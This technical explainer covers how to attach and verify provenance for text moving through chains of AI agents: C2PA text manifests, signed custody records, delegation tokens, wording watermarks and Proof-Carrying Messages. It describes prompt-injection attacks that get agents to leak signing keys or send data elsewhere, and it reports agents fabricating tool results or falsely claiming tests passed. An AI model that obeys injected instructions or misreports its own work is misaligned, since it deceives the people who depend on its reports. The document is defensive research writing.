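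### Three ways to attach a credential to text

A JPEG or PDF has room for a manifest inside the file, but plain text does not. As late as September 2025, C2PA listed text among the formats that needed an external manifest. Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification has three methods for embedding a manifest, or a link to one, in text. Encypher, a company that helped write C2PA's text specification, implements all three in an open-source library.

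A publisher can embed the manifest in a script element in a web page's head, or add a link element there that points to a manifest stored elsewhere. C2PA prefers the link, according to the documentation for writerslogic's *c2pa-html* library. The hash excludes the script element containing an embedded manifest, but it covers the whole page when a link is used, so changing the manifest's address breaks the binding.

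Both forms bind the credential to the page's exact bytes, so a content management system or delivery network that changes spacing or quotation mark style invalidates it, even if the wording stays the same. The publisher has to sign the page after the last program has processed it. A page that changes at every visit needs a new signature each time.

For source code, configuration files and Markdown, the manifest or its address goes into a comment, between the markers "BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST" and "END C2PA MANIFEST". The library *c2pa-structured-text* supports the comment styles of languages from Python to SQL. Unlike the other methods, this one leaves text that a model is likely to notice. A model that condenses a signed Markdown file might copy the comment into its summary, even though the manifest belongs to the original file. A validator would catch this because the hash would not match.

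C2PA embeds a manifest in plain text as invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors, which normally pick a variant of the character before them, such as the color version of an emoji. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can encode the manifest one byte at a time. It adds the selectors to the end of the text, after an invisible marker character. To check the text, a validator removes the selectors, converts the rest to a standard Unicode form so that two encodings of "é" count as the same, and hashes the result.

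The translation makes the manifest about four times as large. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the web, 16 of the selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. If all byte values were equally common, the average would be (16 × 3 + 240 × 4) / 256, or about 3.94 bytes. A 10,000-byte manifest would then add 39,375 bytes to the supplier's 62-byte sentence about the valve. For any mix of byte values, it would add between 30,000 and 40,000 bytes.

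| Method | Bytes added for a 10,000-byte manifest | What the hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters in plain text | About 39,000 | The text without the selectors |
| Comment with the manifest's address | About 100 | The file's stored bytes |
| Script element in a web page | About 13,400 | The page without the script element |
| Link element in a web page | About 100 | The whole page, including the link |

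The figure for the script element is larger than 10,000 because Base64, the encoding it uses, turns every three bytes into four characters.

At this size, a message can't carry a separate plain-text credential for each claim. Credentials for twelve claims would take more than 470,000 bytes. The format also allows only one manifest per text, and Encypher's library reports an error if it finds two. If an agent pastes two signed texts into one message, the message therefore fails validation, even if both texts are intact.

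Copying part of a text also breaks the credential. The selectors are at the end, so a copy of the first paragraph doesn't include them. A copy of the last paragraph may include them, but the hash was computed over the whole text and no longer matches. To keep the credential along with a quote, a harness has to keep the whole signed page.

### Objections from the Unicode Consortium's members

In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) raised the invisible characters with the committee that maintains the Unicode standard. They pointed out that C2PA uses valid characters in a way the standard does not allow. Unicode defines a variation sequence as one visible character followed by one selector, but a manifest needs thousands of selectors in a row.

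They also recalled that Unicode had deprecated or abandoned earlier invisible markup, including language tags, because such characters can break search and the joining of letters on screen. They granted that C2PA's design is unlikely to cause those two problems. They attributed C2PA's haste to the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. Constable and Hadley would expect formats such as HTML and PDF to hold that mark, but they thought regulators might expect it even in a plain text file.

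The paper contained no proposal. The committee discussed it that month, and the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) list fragility, security and conformance as the issues. The committee recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and assigned a member to clarify which uses of variation selectors break the rules.

In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) went further in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*. They recommended that software display every misplaced selector as a missing character, usually an empty box, for security, because hidden characters can smuggle instructions into a model's input. Under their proposed definition, the marker that C2PA places before its selectors cannot start a variation sequence, so all 10,000 selectors in the example would count as misplaced. Software that followed the proposal would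 show 10,000 boxes at the end of the text.

The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* revises the wording on variation sequences and conformance, and the consortium's editors planned the final release for 15 September 2026. Developers should read the final wording and test their own display software before using the plain-text method. According to the documentation for the library *c2pa_unstructured_text*, C2PA reserves that method for cases where no other is feasible.

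### Between the signed page and the model

Encypher's documentation states that the invisible characters persist through copy and paste, but it reports no test of this. It also does not say whether they survive text extraction from a page or reach a model's input. The discussion below is therefore inferred from how the formats work.

A program that extracts a web page's readable text normally discards the page's head, including the credential. Plain text is more likely to keep its selectors, but many programs delete invisible characters when cleaning text, and there is good reason for a harness to do so as a defense against hidden instructions. Any selectors that did reach the model would take up at least several thousand tokens, the units in which a model reads text, and would be useless to it because it cannot compute the hash or check the signature by reading them.

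So the harness has to check the credential before the model sees the page:

1. Save the page's bytes exactly as they arrived.
2. Find the manifest, validate it and compare the signer's name with the expected one.
3. Store the result with the page, including the signer and the time of the check.
4. Extract the text, remove invisible characters and pass the text to the model.

If the page only links to its manifest, the harness must make a second request in step 2. C2PA warns that such links can "phone home", revealing to whoever runs the address that someone is examining the file. A harness should therefore limit which addresses it follows.

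The reader agent then writes its note about the valve. The supplier's signature does not cover this new text, which has no credential unless the reader's harness issues one. The same applies to each later summary. C2PA can recover a lost manifest through an invisible watermark in the content or a fingerprint that matches near-duplicates, but a model that rewrites the page in its own words is unlikely to leave enough of it for either to work.

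Credentials on AI-written text may become common. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* describes a rollout of automatic C2PA metadata on AI-generated content, including text, starting in August 2026. Such a credential could identify the summarizer's output as AI-generated, but it would lead back to the supplier's page only if the software also recorded that page as an ingredient.

The reader's harness can still send the supplier's original page and its manifest alongside the note, because an A2A message can include raw bytes. The summarizer's harness can then verify the supplier's signature itself, even if another company runs the reader agent, and find the quoted sentence in the signed page. This works at every later hop as long as each harness forwards the page. A signature on an agent's message identifies the agent that sent the note, not the publisher of the page.

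### What a trusted credential leaves open

C2PA states in its 2025 explainer that credentials do not show whether provenance data is true. A validator can establish that the data is well-formed and unaltered and that the signer is on the list. The credential's assertions, such as who wrote the page or which edits it went through, may still be wrong, and no provenance record can confirm the supplier's test result. Some assertions are not the signer's own observations. The specification lets a manifest include information that the signing software gathered from elsewhere, and has a field to record that a person typed it in or that an outside server supplied it.

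The supplier's signature does help if the supplier later changes its claim. Suppose it signs the page with a trusted time-stamp, then changes 500 hours to 300 in March. An analyst with only a saved copy and a hash can show what the harness stored, but the supplier could say the harness's owner altered the copy before hashing it. With a signed copy, the analyst can show that someone with the supplier's key signed the figure of 500, and that the signed page existed by the time on the stamp.

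*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) summarizes a detailed technical study of the C2PA specifications and concludes that they are not yet fit for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence, journalism and financial disclosures.

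## Signing each handoff between agents

The supplier's signature does not cover the reader agent's note or any later message. Each harness therefore has to sign its own agent's output so that others can check who sent those messages and whether they have changed.

An encrypted connection does not replace a signature. With mutual TLS, two services show each other certificates, and nobody on the network can then alter the summarizer's message on its way to the analyst. But that protection ends on arrival, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed but Not Safe*, so the analyst cannot prove to the report writer what the summarizer sent. A signature stays with the message through later relays, queues and logs.

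Each person who handles physical evidence signs a chain-of-custody document when the evidence changes hands. Harnesses can build an equivalent out of linked, signed records.

### Building the chain

When an agent in the valve chain finishes a message, its harness does the following:

1. It hashes the message exactly as it will send it.
2. It writes a record with that hash, the sender, the receiver, the time and the hash of the record that came with the agent's input.
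3. It puts the record into a fixed byte form and signs it with its private key.
4. It sends the message, the new record and all the earlier records to the next harness.

A JSON record needs a fixed form before it is hashed because two programs can write the same record with different field order or spacing, and either difference would change the hash. RFC 8785 prescribes one order and one spacing.

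The finished report about the valve would arrive with four records. The hashes here are illustrative and have four characters, while a real SHA-256 hash has 64.

| Record | Signer | Hash of the message | Hash of the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader's harness | 7c1e | none |
| 2 | Summarizer's harness | 03ba | d94f |
| 3 | Analyst's harness | e582 | 61a0 |
| 4 | Report writer's harness | 2f9d | b7c3 |

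Record 1 has no predecessor, but the reader's harness can add a hash of its saved copy of the supplier's page, which links the chain to the evidence store.

An auditor works backward from the report. She hashes it, compares the result with 2f9d, and checks the signature on record 4 with the report writer's public key. Then she hashes record 3, compares the result with b7c3, checks that record's signature, and continues in the same way to record 1. She needs a list of the four harnesses' public keys, because anyone can make a key and sign with it. She also needs the intermediate messages to see what the summarizer wrote, so the harnesses should store every message they send.

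In the protocol of *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), each agent verifies the whole trace before it starts work, so the check need not wait for an auditor. The signed messages also contain the remaining work, a deadline and the set of agents allowed to take part. The receiver compares that set with the one in the first message, so an agent partway along the chain cannot add others to it.

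### Altered, dropped and reordered records

| Change | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| A stranger edits record 2 | The signature on record 2 fails, and its hash is no longer 61a0 |
| The summarizer's operator edits record 2 and signs it again | The signature passes, but the hash is no longer 61a0 |
| Someone removes record 2 | Record 1 hashes to d94f, but record 3 gives 61a0 |
| Someone swaps records 2 and 3 | The hashes on both sides of the swap fail to match |
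| Someone removes record 4 | The other three records pass, but the report does not hash to e582 |

The links let a verifier detect a removed record. If each harness signed its message without the previous hash, someone could remove record 2 and the other three signatures would still pass. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) lists this removal as the only one of four structural edits that independent signatures miss.

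A chain is weakest at its end, because no later record refers to the last one. An auditor who holds the report will notice that record 4 is missing. But if someone also withholds the report and presents the analysis as the final product, records 1 to 3 pass every check. Liu and Yu have each signer state how many records the chain should contain at that point, and their verifier rejects any other number. This exposes missing earlier records but not a missing last one, since the analyst's record correctly gives the length as three.

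Closing other gaps requires extra fields. A signed record from last year's valve comparison still has a valid signature, so Liu and Yu add an expiry time and a nonce, a random value that a verifier accepts only once. But each verifier keeps its own list of nonces, so someone could reuse a record at a second verifier. The prototype also lacks a signed sequence number, which it would need to show the order of two notes the reader sends in one run.

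The chain also doesn't always show whether a message arrived. The analyst's record includes the hash of the summarizer's record, which acknowledges receipt, but an agent that receives a message and produces nothing leaves no such trace. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tests signed receipts, in which the receiver states that it admitted a particular message under a particular policy. The verifier rejected all 700 test cases in which a valid signature covered altered details. It accepted 100 cases with a missing receipt, all under a setting that made receipts optional. Under that setting, an attacker can delete a receipt instead of forging one.

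### A stolen key and a false parent

Liu and Yu compare three ways to link records. They call the agent that delegates work the parent and the agent that accepts it the child. If each harness in the valve chain calls the next, the summarizer is the analyst's parent.

The structure built above is a signed linked list. In a Merkle chain, each record instead contains a single hash computed from all the records so far. With four records, the harness would hash records 1 and 2 together, then 3 and 4, and then hash the two results into one value, the root. To prove that record 2 belongs under the root, someone needs only the hash of record 1 and the hash of the second pair. For a chain of 1,000 records, the proof takes ten hashes. This saves work for a verifier checking one record, but not for one checking the full path, as Liu and Yu's verifier does.

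In the co-signed graph, both parties sign any link that crosses between companies. The text they sign combines a fixed tag, the hash of the parent's record, and the child's entire record with the list of signatures left blank. The tag stops anyone from presenting the signature as one from another protocol. The child then signs its completed record.

Suppose a thief steals the analyst's key and wants the claim "proven reliable" to look like a conclusion drawn from an independent laboratory's work. The thief takes a signed record that the laboratory's agent published about another job, puts its hash into a new record containing the false claim, and signs the new record with the analyst's key. With a linked list or a Merkle chain, every check passes, because the laboratory's record is genuine and neither format requires the laboratory to confirm that it delegated anything to the analyst. With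 the co-signed graph, the check fails because the link lacks the laboratory's signature.

| Keys the attacker holds | What the attacker tries | Linked list | Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child's | Claim a false parent | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| The parent's | Rewrite the parent's record after the child has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
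| One company's, for a run of its own records | Rewrite all of them to the end of the chain | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both parties' | Invent a link between them | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The third row matters most to a company that runs all its own agents, because that company holds all four keys. It could change the summarizer's record and reissue the two records after it, and an outsider would notice only if they had kept an earlier copy.

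Liu and Yu also ran 27,000 malformed chains through their verifier, which rejected them all. They wrote the attacks themselves and present the result as a test of their code. Their security argument relies on the signature and hash functions.

The computation takes little time. Checking the links of a chain five levels deep took 0.02 milliseconds for the linked list, 0.07 for the Merkle chain and 0.5 for the co-signed graph. In a live run on one machine, with A2A, an MCP tool and a local language model, a task took 771 milliseconds on average without records, 826 with a linked list and 813 with co-signing. The linked list involves less work than co-signing, so its slower time suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise from the model, which accounted for most of each run. The main drawback of co-signing is that the parent has to be online when the child accepts the work. If the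 parent refuses or doesn't answer in time, the delegation fails.

A linked list is enough within one company, but co-signing is worth the extra request between companies, at least where a false claim about who commissioned the work could do damage.

### Why the harness signs and not the model

A language model's context is a poor place to keep a private key, because anything in it can end up in the model's output. A web page with hidden instructions could get the reader agent to print the key or sign whatever the page's author wanted.

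In Liu and Yu's design, the software that runs the agent hashes the output after the model has finished and before anything leaves the system. The agent doesn't hold the key or fill in any signed field. Chen and colleagues also kept their key out of every prompt, and they used a test that searched each request to the models for the key's bytes.

This moves the trust to whoever runs the harness. *Notarized Agents* (2026) reviews several formats for signed records of agents' actions and examines who holds the signing key. In Agent Receipts, an open specification, the agent platform signs. In a commercial MCP proxy from Attested Intelligence, the signing component also belongs to the operator. Both keep the key from the model, but a dishonest operator can still sign a false record.

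### A signed false statement

The main objection to signing handoffs is that a signature doesn't show the message is true, since the harness signs whatever the model wrote. The same objection applies to content credentials.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters in synthetic tasks. An orchestrator agent reads a user's request and lists its mandatory requirements, each as an exact quotation with a rule that code can test. Code signs the list, two worker agents propose settings, and a merger agent decides. Code checks the decision against the rules before anything takes effect. An unsafe result is a decision that takes effect and breaks a requirement in the original request.

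When a relay altered a requirement in transit, Qwen3-8B produced an unsafe result in 79.2% of runs with unsigned lists, because the code checked the decision against the forged requirement. With signed lists, it produced no unsafe results but also no useful ones, because the system stopped as soon as the signature check failed.

Then the attack moved to before the signing step. A single planted line raised the unsafe share with signed lists considerably:

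| Model | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, line planted before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every unsafe run under this attack, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. These errors occurred even though the code rejected any quotation that didn't appear word for word in the request. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B produced no unsafe results when the experimenters gave it correct lists. The experiments used small models on artificial tasks, and larger models may extract requirements more reliably, but a signature would still not show whether the list was correct.

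Stricter checks before signing would help but would also block some harmless requests. Chen and colleagues tested a set that blocked all the planted lines but also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. They built the checks' word lists from the same templates as the attacks, so a real attacker would probably get more planted lines past the checks.

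Signatures still show who said what. The summarizer's record commits its operator to the sentence "The X200 valve ran 500 hours in tests without failure." Through the previous hash, it also commits the operator to having worked from a note that still contained the words "in its own tests", so the operator can't later say that the reader had already cut them. An auditor with the stored messages can trace the error to the summarizer and ask its operator to fix it, or remove the operator's key from the accepted list. Without signatures, each of the four operators could blame another.

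Signing each handoff is useful when several companies share a chain and have reason to dispute what happened. It helps much less when one company runs all the agents and already has its own logs. The benefit also comes after the fact, when the company may already have bought the valve.

### Recording the human's permission

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol, or HDP (Dalugoda, 2026), records who asked for the work, which a chain of custody for messages leaves out. The chain starts with a person's approval, in the form of a signed token that travels with the task. The token identifies the person and states the purpose in ordinary language, along with the sensitivity of the data and whether agents may use the network. It can also list permitted tools and cap the number of hops. It expires after 24 hours by default and is valid for only one session.

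Each agent that receives the task appends a hop, with a sequence number, its identifier, the time and a short summary of what it is doing. The signature on a hop covers the original approval and all earlier hops, including their signatures. A verifier rejects the token if the signatures fail, the numbering has gaps, or the chain is longer than the person allowed. It needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and a clock, so it can work offline. According to Dalugoda, a ten-hop token is about 4 to 8 kilobytes and takes under 2 milliseconds to verify.

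For the valve, such a token could show that an engineer asked for a comparison and that four agents took part. The hop record has no field for a hash of the agent's output, so the auditor could not connect the token to the summarizer's sentence. Someone can also remove the final hop and leave a shorter chain that still verifies.

Dalugoda acknowledges a more serious limit. In version 0.1, the issuer's key signs every hop, so a hop signature proves that the issuer recorded the hop but not that the named agent produced it. An auditor has to trust the issuer about whether the summarizer or the analyst acted. An attacker also needs to steal only one key, and the protocol's threat model excludes that theft. Dalugoda plans a separate key for each agent in version 0.2.

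A verifier also cannot catch a false summary. If a malicious page tricks the reader agent into sending data elsewhere and the agent records "fetched supplier's page", the hop is genuine but its description is wrong. Dalugoda leaves this problem to the application.

### What a signed Agent Card covers

A2A already has signatures, but they apply to the Agent Card. A client reads the card before it has any other reason to trust the agent, and uses it to find the address to call, the authentication method and the supported extensions. According to *Card Signing*, in the documentation for the open-source agent framework AG2, someone who substitutes a card could send the client's calls to another host, drop the authentication requirement or advertise capabilities that the agent lacks. In AG2, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately.

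To sign a card, the operator converts it to RFC 8785 form and signs the result. The signature identifies the key and can include an address where clients can fetch it, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. Clients should accept only key addresses they already trust, because someone who replaces the whole card can also replace the key address.

A signed card confirms that the analyst's harness has the right address for the summarizer, but it doesn't verify the sentence that the summarizer then sends. Chen and colleagues note that the A2A specification has no integrity fields for messages, their parts or artifacts. A developer who wants signed handoffs has to put the custody records in the metadata and arrange for the receiving side to read them.

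### Drafts that nobody has adopted yet

Several people have proposed common formats as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Anyone can submit one, and publication doesn't mean the IETF endorses it. A draft expires after six months unless its writers update it.

HDP is one of these. Dalugoda submitted it to the IETF's working group on remote attestation, and in March 2026 the paper listed it as an active individual submission that still needed community review before any group could adopt it. That draft has lapsed unless a new version has appeared since. HDP isn't interoperable with a rival, the Intent Provenance Protocol, which requires agents to query a central registry for revoked permissions before every action. HDP relies on short-lived tokens instead.

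Two other proposals concern the records themselves. *Notarized Agents* describes a signed receipt, drafted by Tom Farley of ScopeBlind, for decisions about whether one machine may access another. In May 2026, Mirja Kuehlewind and Henk Birkholz published the first version of an architecture for auditing delegation between agents.

The status of such documents changes quickly. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposed a way for agents to reveal only part of their A2A descriptions. The draft was last revised on 2 March, and by 3 September the IETF's tracker listed it as inactive and replaced by another draft. A developer who builds on any of these documents should record the exact version and expect to change the format later.

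### Signals in the wording

All these records are stored alongside the text, so they are lost when someone pastes the report into an email. Researchers have tried to encode a record in the choice of words, so that copying the text also copies the record.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Implicit Execution Tracing, which gives each agent a secret key. As the agent writes, the key slightly shifts the probabilities of the possible next tokens. A reader won't notice the shift, but an auditor with all the keys can score each stretch of text against each key, find the points where the best match changes, and assign each stretch to an agent. With groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models given only the text got less than a third right.

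Chang and Echizen (2025), in *Chronology of Multi-Agent Interactions for Provenance of Evolving Information*, try to preserve the order of the agents as well. Their record, which they call a symbolic chronicle, lists which agent acted at each step. Each possible list corresponds to a different half of the model's vocabulary, and the model favors words from the half that matches the current list. The next agent's software recovers the list from the incoming text by counting words, adds the new agent, and has the model favor words from the half that matches the new list.

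The software adds a constant to the model's raw score for each favored token, which multiplies that token's odds relative to unfavored tokens by e raised to the constant, or about 2.7 for a constant of 1 and about 20 for a constant of 3. With two to four copies of a one-billion-parameter model and up to six steps, constants of 2 and 3 gave near-perfect recovery but made the text less fluent. With a constant of 1, accuracy fell as the chain grew, because a misread name carries over into all later lists.

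The decoder has to test every possible list, and there are (n + 1)^T of them for n agents and T steps, since a step can also be empty. The valve chain, with four agents and four steps, has 625 possible lists, while ten agents and ten steps would have almost 26 billion. Any agent with the shared codebook could also write a text that encodes a false history, so the lists are not cryptographic signatures.

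How well these signals survive paraphrase depends on how heavy the rewriting is. Nian and colleagues translated text from a four-agent chain into another language and back, and told the auditor where each agent's text began. Token accuracy fell by 2.4% through French and 5.3% through Chinese. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6%. They state that heavier rewriting gradually erodes the signal. Chang and Echizen tested synonym replacement but not paraphrase. At the strongest setting, accuracy with two agents stayed above 90% until more than 60% of the words had changed. With four agents, it stayed above 90% until between 40% and 50% had changed. At the weakest setting, accuracy fell toward chance.

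A test of a different watermark suggests that a full paraphrase makes detection less reliable. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a second language model rewrote the marked texts, and detection fell to 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for another, although the meaning stayed close to the original. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) also describes word-level watermarks as fragile once another model rewrites the text.

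The agents in the valve example rewrite the text at every hop. Implicit Execution Tracing would therefore at best identify the report writer, because the summarizer's signal would be lost with its sentence. A chronicle could still name all four agents, provided that each one cooperated and passed the list on. Single claims are also too short for Implicit Execution Tracing. Nian and colleagues got their best accuracy by averaging over 64 tokens, and "The X200 valve is proven reliable" has perhaps ten. The method also has to alter the model's token probabilities directly, which developers who use a hosted model usually can't do to the necessary degree.

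*TRACE* (2026) places one of its two signals in the pattern of actions an agent takes, so rewording the text does not change it. An auditor needs the record of those actions to read this signal and cannot recover it from the report alone.

Even a perfect signal of this kind identifies only the agent that wrote the words. It could show that the analyst wrote a sentence about the valve, but the wording would not show that the figure of 500 hours came from the supplier's page. The reader would still need a pointer to that page.

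## Proving what an agent did with records it cannot write

When a coding agent tells another agent "the tests passed", or a customer-service agent writes "Alice approved this refund", the source is an event in the sender's own run, not a page the receiver can fetch. A signature on the message shows who made the claim, but the receiver still has to trust the sender's account of the event.

Agents' reports of their own work are weak evidence, because models sometimes report values that their tools never returned. Tool-use benchmarks have done little to expose this. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that they give an invented output and an honest report of failure the same score if both lead to a wrong answer.

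A harness's log is better evidence than the model's own account, but only the harness writes it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. It also made one harness, aider, falsify its record in 28 runs by dropping the model's reply or adding a sentence the model never wrote, and the record's hash chain still verified every time. Even without tampering, SWE-agent saved records that were missing tool calls the model had made in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

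Dai and colleagues had the sandbox keep its own ledger of the traffic between harness and model. By comparing this ledger with the harness's record, they caught 64 of 66 alterations in the GPT-5.5 runs and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

### Proof-Carrying Messages

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) applies the same idea to messages between agents through a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages. The sender attaches log entries that it could not have written, and the receiver checks them before relying on the sender's claim. The name comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe. The proof in PCM is only a signed record of an event, so it is as reliable as whoever recorded the event.

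The central part is the signer, a service that runs outside the agent's control, for example on another machine. It holds all the keys and keeps an append-only log, to which it can add entries but not change or remove old ones. A message goes through four stages:

1. Before each tool call, the agent asks the signer for a decision. The signer allows the call, flags it, denies it or asks a named person, and logs what happened.
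2. After the call, the signer logs the result. If the agent ran the tool itself, the signer marks the result T1, the agent's own report. If a separate program ran the tool and reported the result over its own connection, the signer marks it T2.
3. To send a message, the agent fetches the entries that back its claims and puts them in the message. The signer then signs all of it in the name of the run that asked.
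4. The receiver checks the signature and the entries offline, using public keys it already holds.

The signer sets the T1 or T2 mark according to who delivered the result, so an agent cannot change the mark by writing "T2" into its own report.

The receiver then gives each claim one of three results:

| Result | Meaning | Example for "the tests passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | The evidence checks out, and someone other than the agent recorded what the claim states | A separate program ran the test command and recorded success |
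| Unproven | The evidence is missing, inconclusive or only the agent's word | The agent ran the tests and reported success |
| Failed | The claim is malformed, the evidence doesn't verify, or it doesn't match the claim | The separate program recorded a failure |

One failed claim is enough to reject the whole message. If no claim failed but some are unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and the receiver should treat the unproven claims as only the sender's word.

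Version 0.1 has only four types of claim: a test command passed, a named person approved a call, the run reached a network host, or the run wrote a file with certain contents. Each has strict rules. For instance, a test claim fails if the command ends in "|| true", which makes the command report success even when the tests fail.

### A $120 refund

In Ghosh's main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A has already asked the signer for a grant, a signed statement of what A may request. The signer asked a person, Alice, to approve the terms. She approved refund requests of up to $200 on order 81, valid for an hour, and did not allow A to pass the grant on.

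A's message contains the request, the grant and the claim that Alice approved it. Three log entries back the claim:

- the signer's decision that A's call for a grant needed a person's answer
- the signer's request for approval, which refers to that decision
- Alice's answer, which refers to the request

The answer alone would not be enough, because agents name their own calls. A could name a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it and cite her answer. An early draft of the protocol would have marked that claim proven. With all three entries, B can see which call Alice approved.

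B checks that the message is recent, addressed to it and not a repeat. It confirms that the three entries are in the log and refer to one another, that Alice's approval produced this grant, and that $120 on order 81 is within its terms. The claim is proven, and B accepts the message. Small changes lead to different outcomes:

| What A does | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Asks for $500 | B rejects the message because the grant stops at $200 |
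| Adds "the refund tests passed" without evidence | B accepts the message but marks that claim unproven |
| Changes the recorded hash of one entry | B rejects the message |
| Asks the signer to sign as B | The signer refuses |

If Alice had let A pass the grant on, A could have given another agent the same permission or a narrower one, such as refunds of up to $150. B would then check every step back to Alice.

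### Finding one entry among eight

B has to check that Alice's answer is in the log, but it doesn't need to read the rest. It uses an inclusion proof, a short list of hashes that ties one entry to a value the signer has signed. The method comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, which *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies.

Suppose the log has eight entries and Alice's answer is the sixth. The signer combines their hashes in pairs, as in a Merkle chain, until only the root is left:

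| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 |
| Halves | h1234, h5678 |
| Root | h12345678 |

The signer signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed statement is called a checkpoint. A's message includes the checkpoint, Alice's answer and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. B does the following:

1. It hashes Alice's answer to get h6.
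2. It combines h5 and h6 to get h56.
3. It combines h56 and h78 to get h5678.
4. It combines h1234 and h5678, and compares the result with the signed root.

If anyone had changed a word of Alice's answer, h6 and every hash above it would be different, so B would compute the wrong root. The other seven entries stay private because B sees only hashes.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs only twenty. The log in Ghosh's refund example had nine entries, one more than three hashes can cover, so the proof for Alice's answer needed four.

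A similar proof shows that nobody has rewritten old entries. Suppose B saved the root, h1234, when the log had only four entries. Given h5678, B can combine the two hashes and get the current root, which confirms that the first four entries haven't changed. This works only for someone who kept the old root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains.

A dishonest operator could also show different versions of the log to different people. Laurie and colleagues conclude that clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Under Ghosh's protocol, a receiver can require cosignatures from witnesses, outsiders who sign a checkpoint only if it is consistent with all the earlier ones they have seen. Witnesses are optional. They don't judge whether an entry is true, and transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* notes that logs can contain lies.

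### The benchmark of 712 lies

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 were false. The test used real events, with test suites passing or failing, programs writing files and fetching pages from a local server, and people answering approval requests. The false messages included invented events, failures reported as successes, records from other runs, replays of earlier messages and widened grants.

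The protocol accepted 10 of the 712 lies, rejected 626 and marked 76 as accept-unproven. Ghosh ran the same messages through a receiver for plain A2A, which checks nothing, and through models of six deployed protocols:

| Receiver | What it checks | Lies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing | 712 |
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | The sender's public description | 712 |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended receiver | 702 |
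| RFC 9421 web signatures | The sender's signature, age and repeats | 682 |
| SCITT | Whether cited records are in a known log | 550 |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Signed permission for a purchase | 509 |
| AP2 | Signed permission for a purchase | 504 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | Log entries for each claim | 10 |

When messages had to pass SCITT, AP2 and RFC 9421 together, 365 lies still got through. SCITT can confirm that a record exists, but it has no rule for deciding whether the record supports the claim.

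The gap between 504 and 10 is weak evidence of how well the rival protocols perform their intended tasks. Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the lies, and built the rival receivers from their specifications instead of running the rivals' software. The payment protocols were not meant to verify test results, and 450 of the lies were about tests, hosts or files, where a purchase permission is irrelevant.

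The 10 also comes from a second run. In the first, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies, including 13 that had nothing to do with stale evidence. One loophole involved the address 0127.0.0.1, which the test machine read as 127.0.0.1 and the protocol as 87.0.0.1, so the protocol could accept a sender's false claim to have reached a computer it had never contacted. Ghosh fixed these errors, added 47 messages and ran the test again. The final figure therefore reflects attacks that the protocol's author already knew about, and other kinds of lie may succeed more often.

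Even so, the protocol missed two of the four targets that Ghosh set in advance. These were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had independent evidence. It proved 76 of 78 such claims. In the other two cases, the agent had reached a host that answered "404 Not Found", but the log recorded only that the fetch had failed, so the receiver rejected an honest message. The protocol met the other two targets. It left unproven all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report, and two separately written checking programs agreed on all 926 messages.

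The proof adds a modest amount of data. A message with one claim has a median size of 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof, and one with three claims is 11.7 kilobytes. The two programs took a median of 0.8 and 1.2 milliseconds to check a message. The sender may have to wait about a second for a checkpoint that covers its latest entries. Ordinary code checks the evidence, so none of it has to enter the receiving model's context.

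### When the evidence is out of date

In all ten lies that got through, the cited event had really happened. In five, a test suite passed, then failed after the code changed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent wrote a file twice and cited the first version. The protocol proves that a call succeeded at some point, but not that the tests still pass.

Receivers can reduce the risk by setting an age limit. They should measure it from the oldest entry in the evidence, because a sender can always add newer ones. A receiver that knows when the code last changed can refuse evidence from before that change. For a file, the receiver can hash its own copy, which is the only one of these checks that fully rules out a later change.

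Ghosh has designed a stricter rule for a later version. The signer would name the run's latest entry in each message, and the sender would have to include every entry from the claimed event up to that point. Because the entries in a run are hash-linked, the sender couldn't leave out a later failure. The rule would add about a kilobyte per entry and would still miss a failure in a different run.

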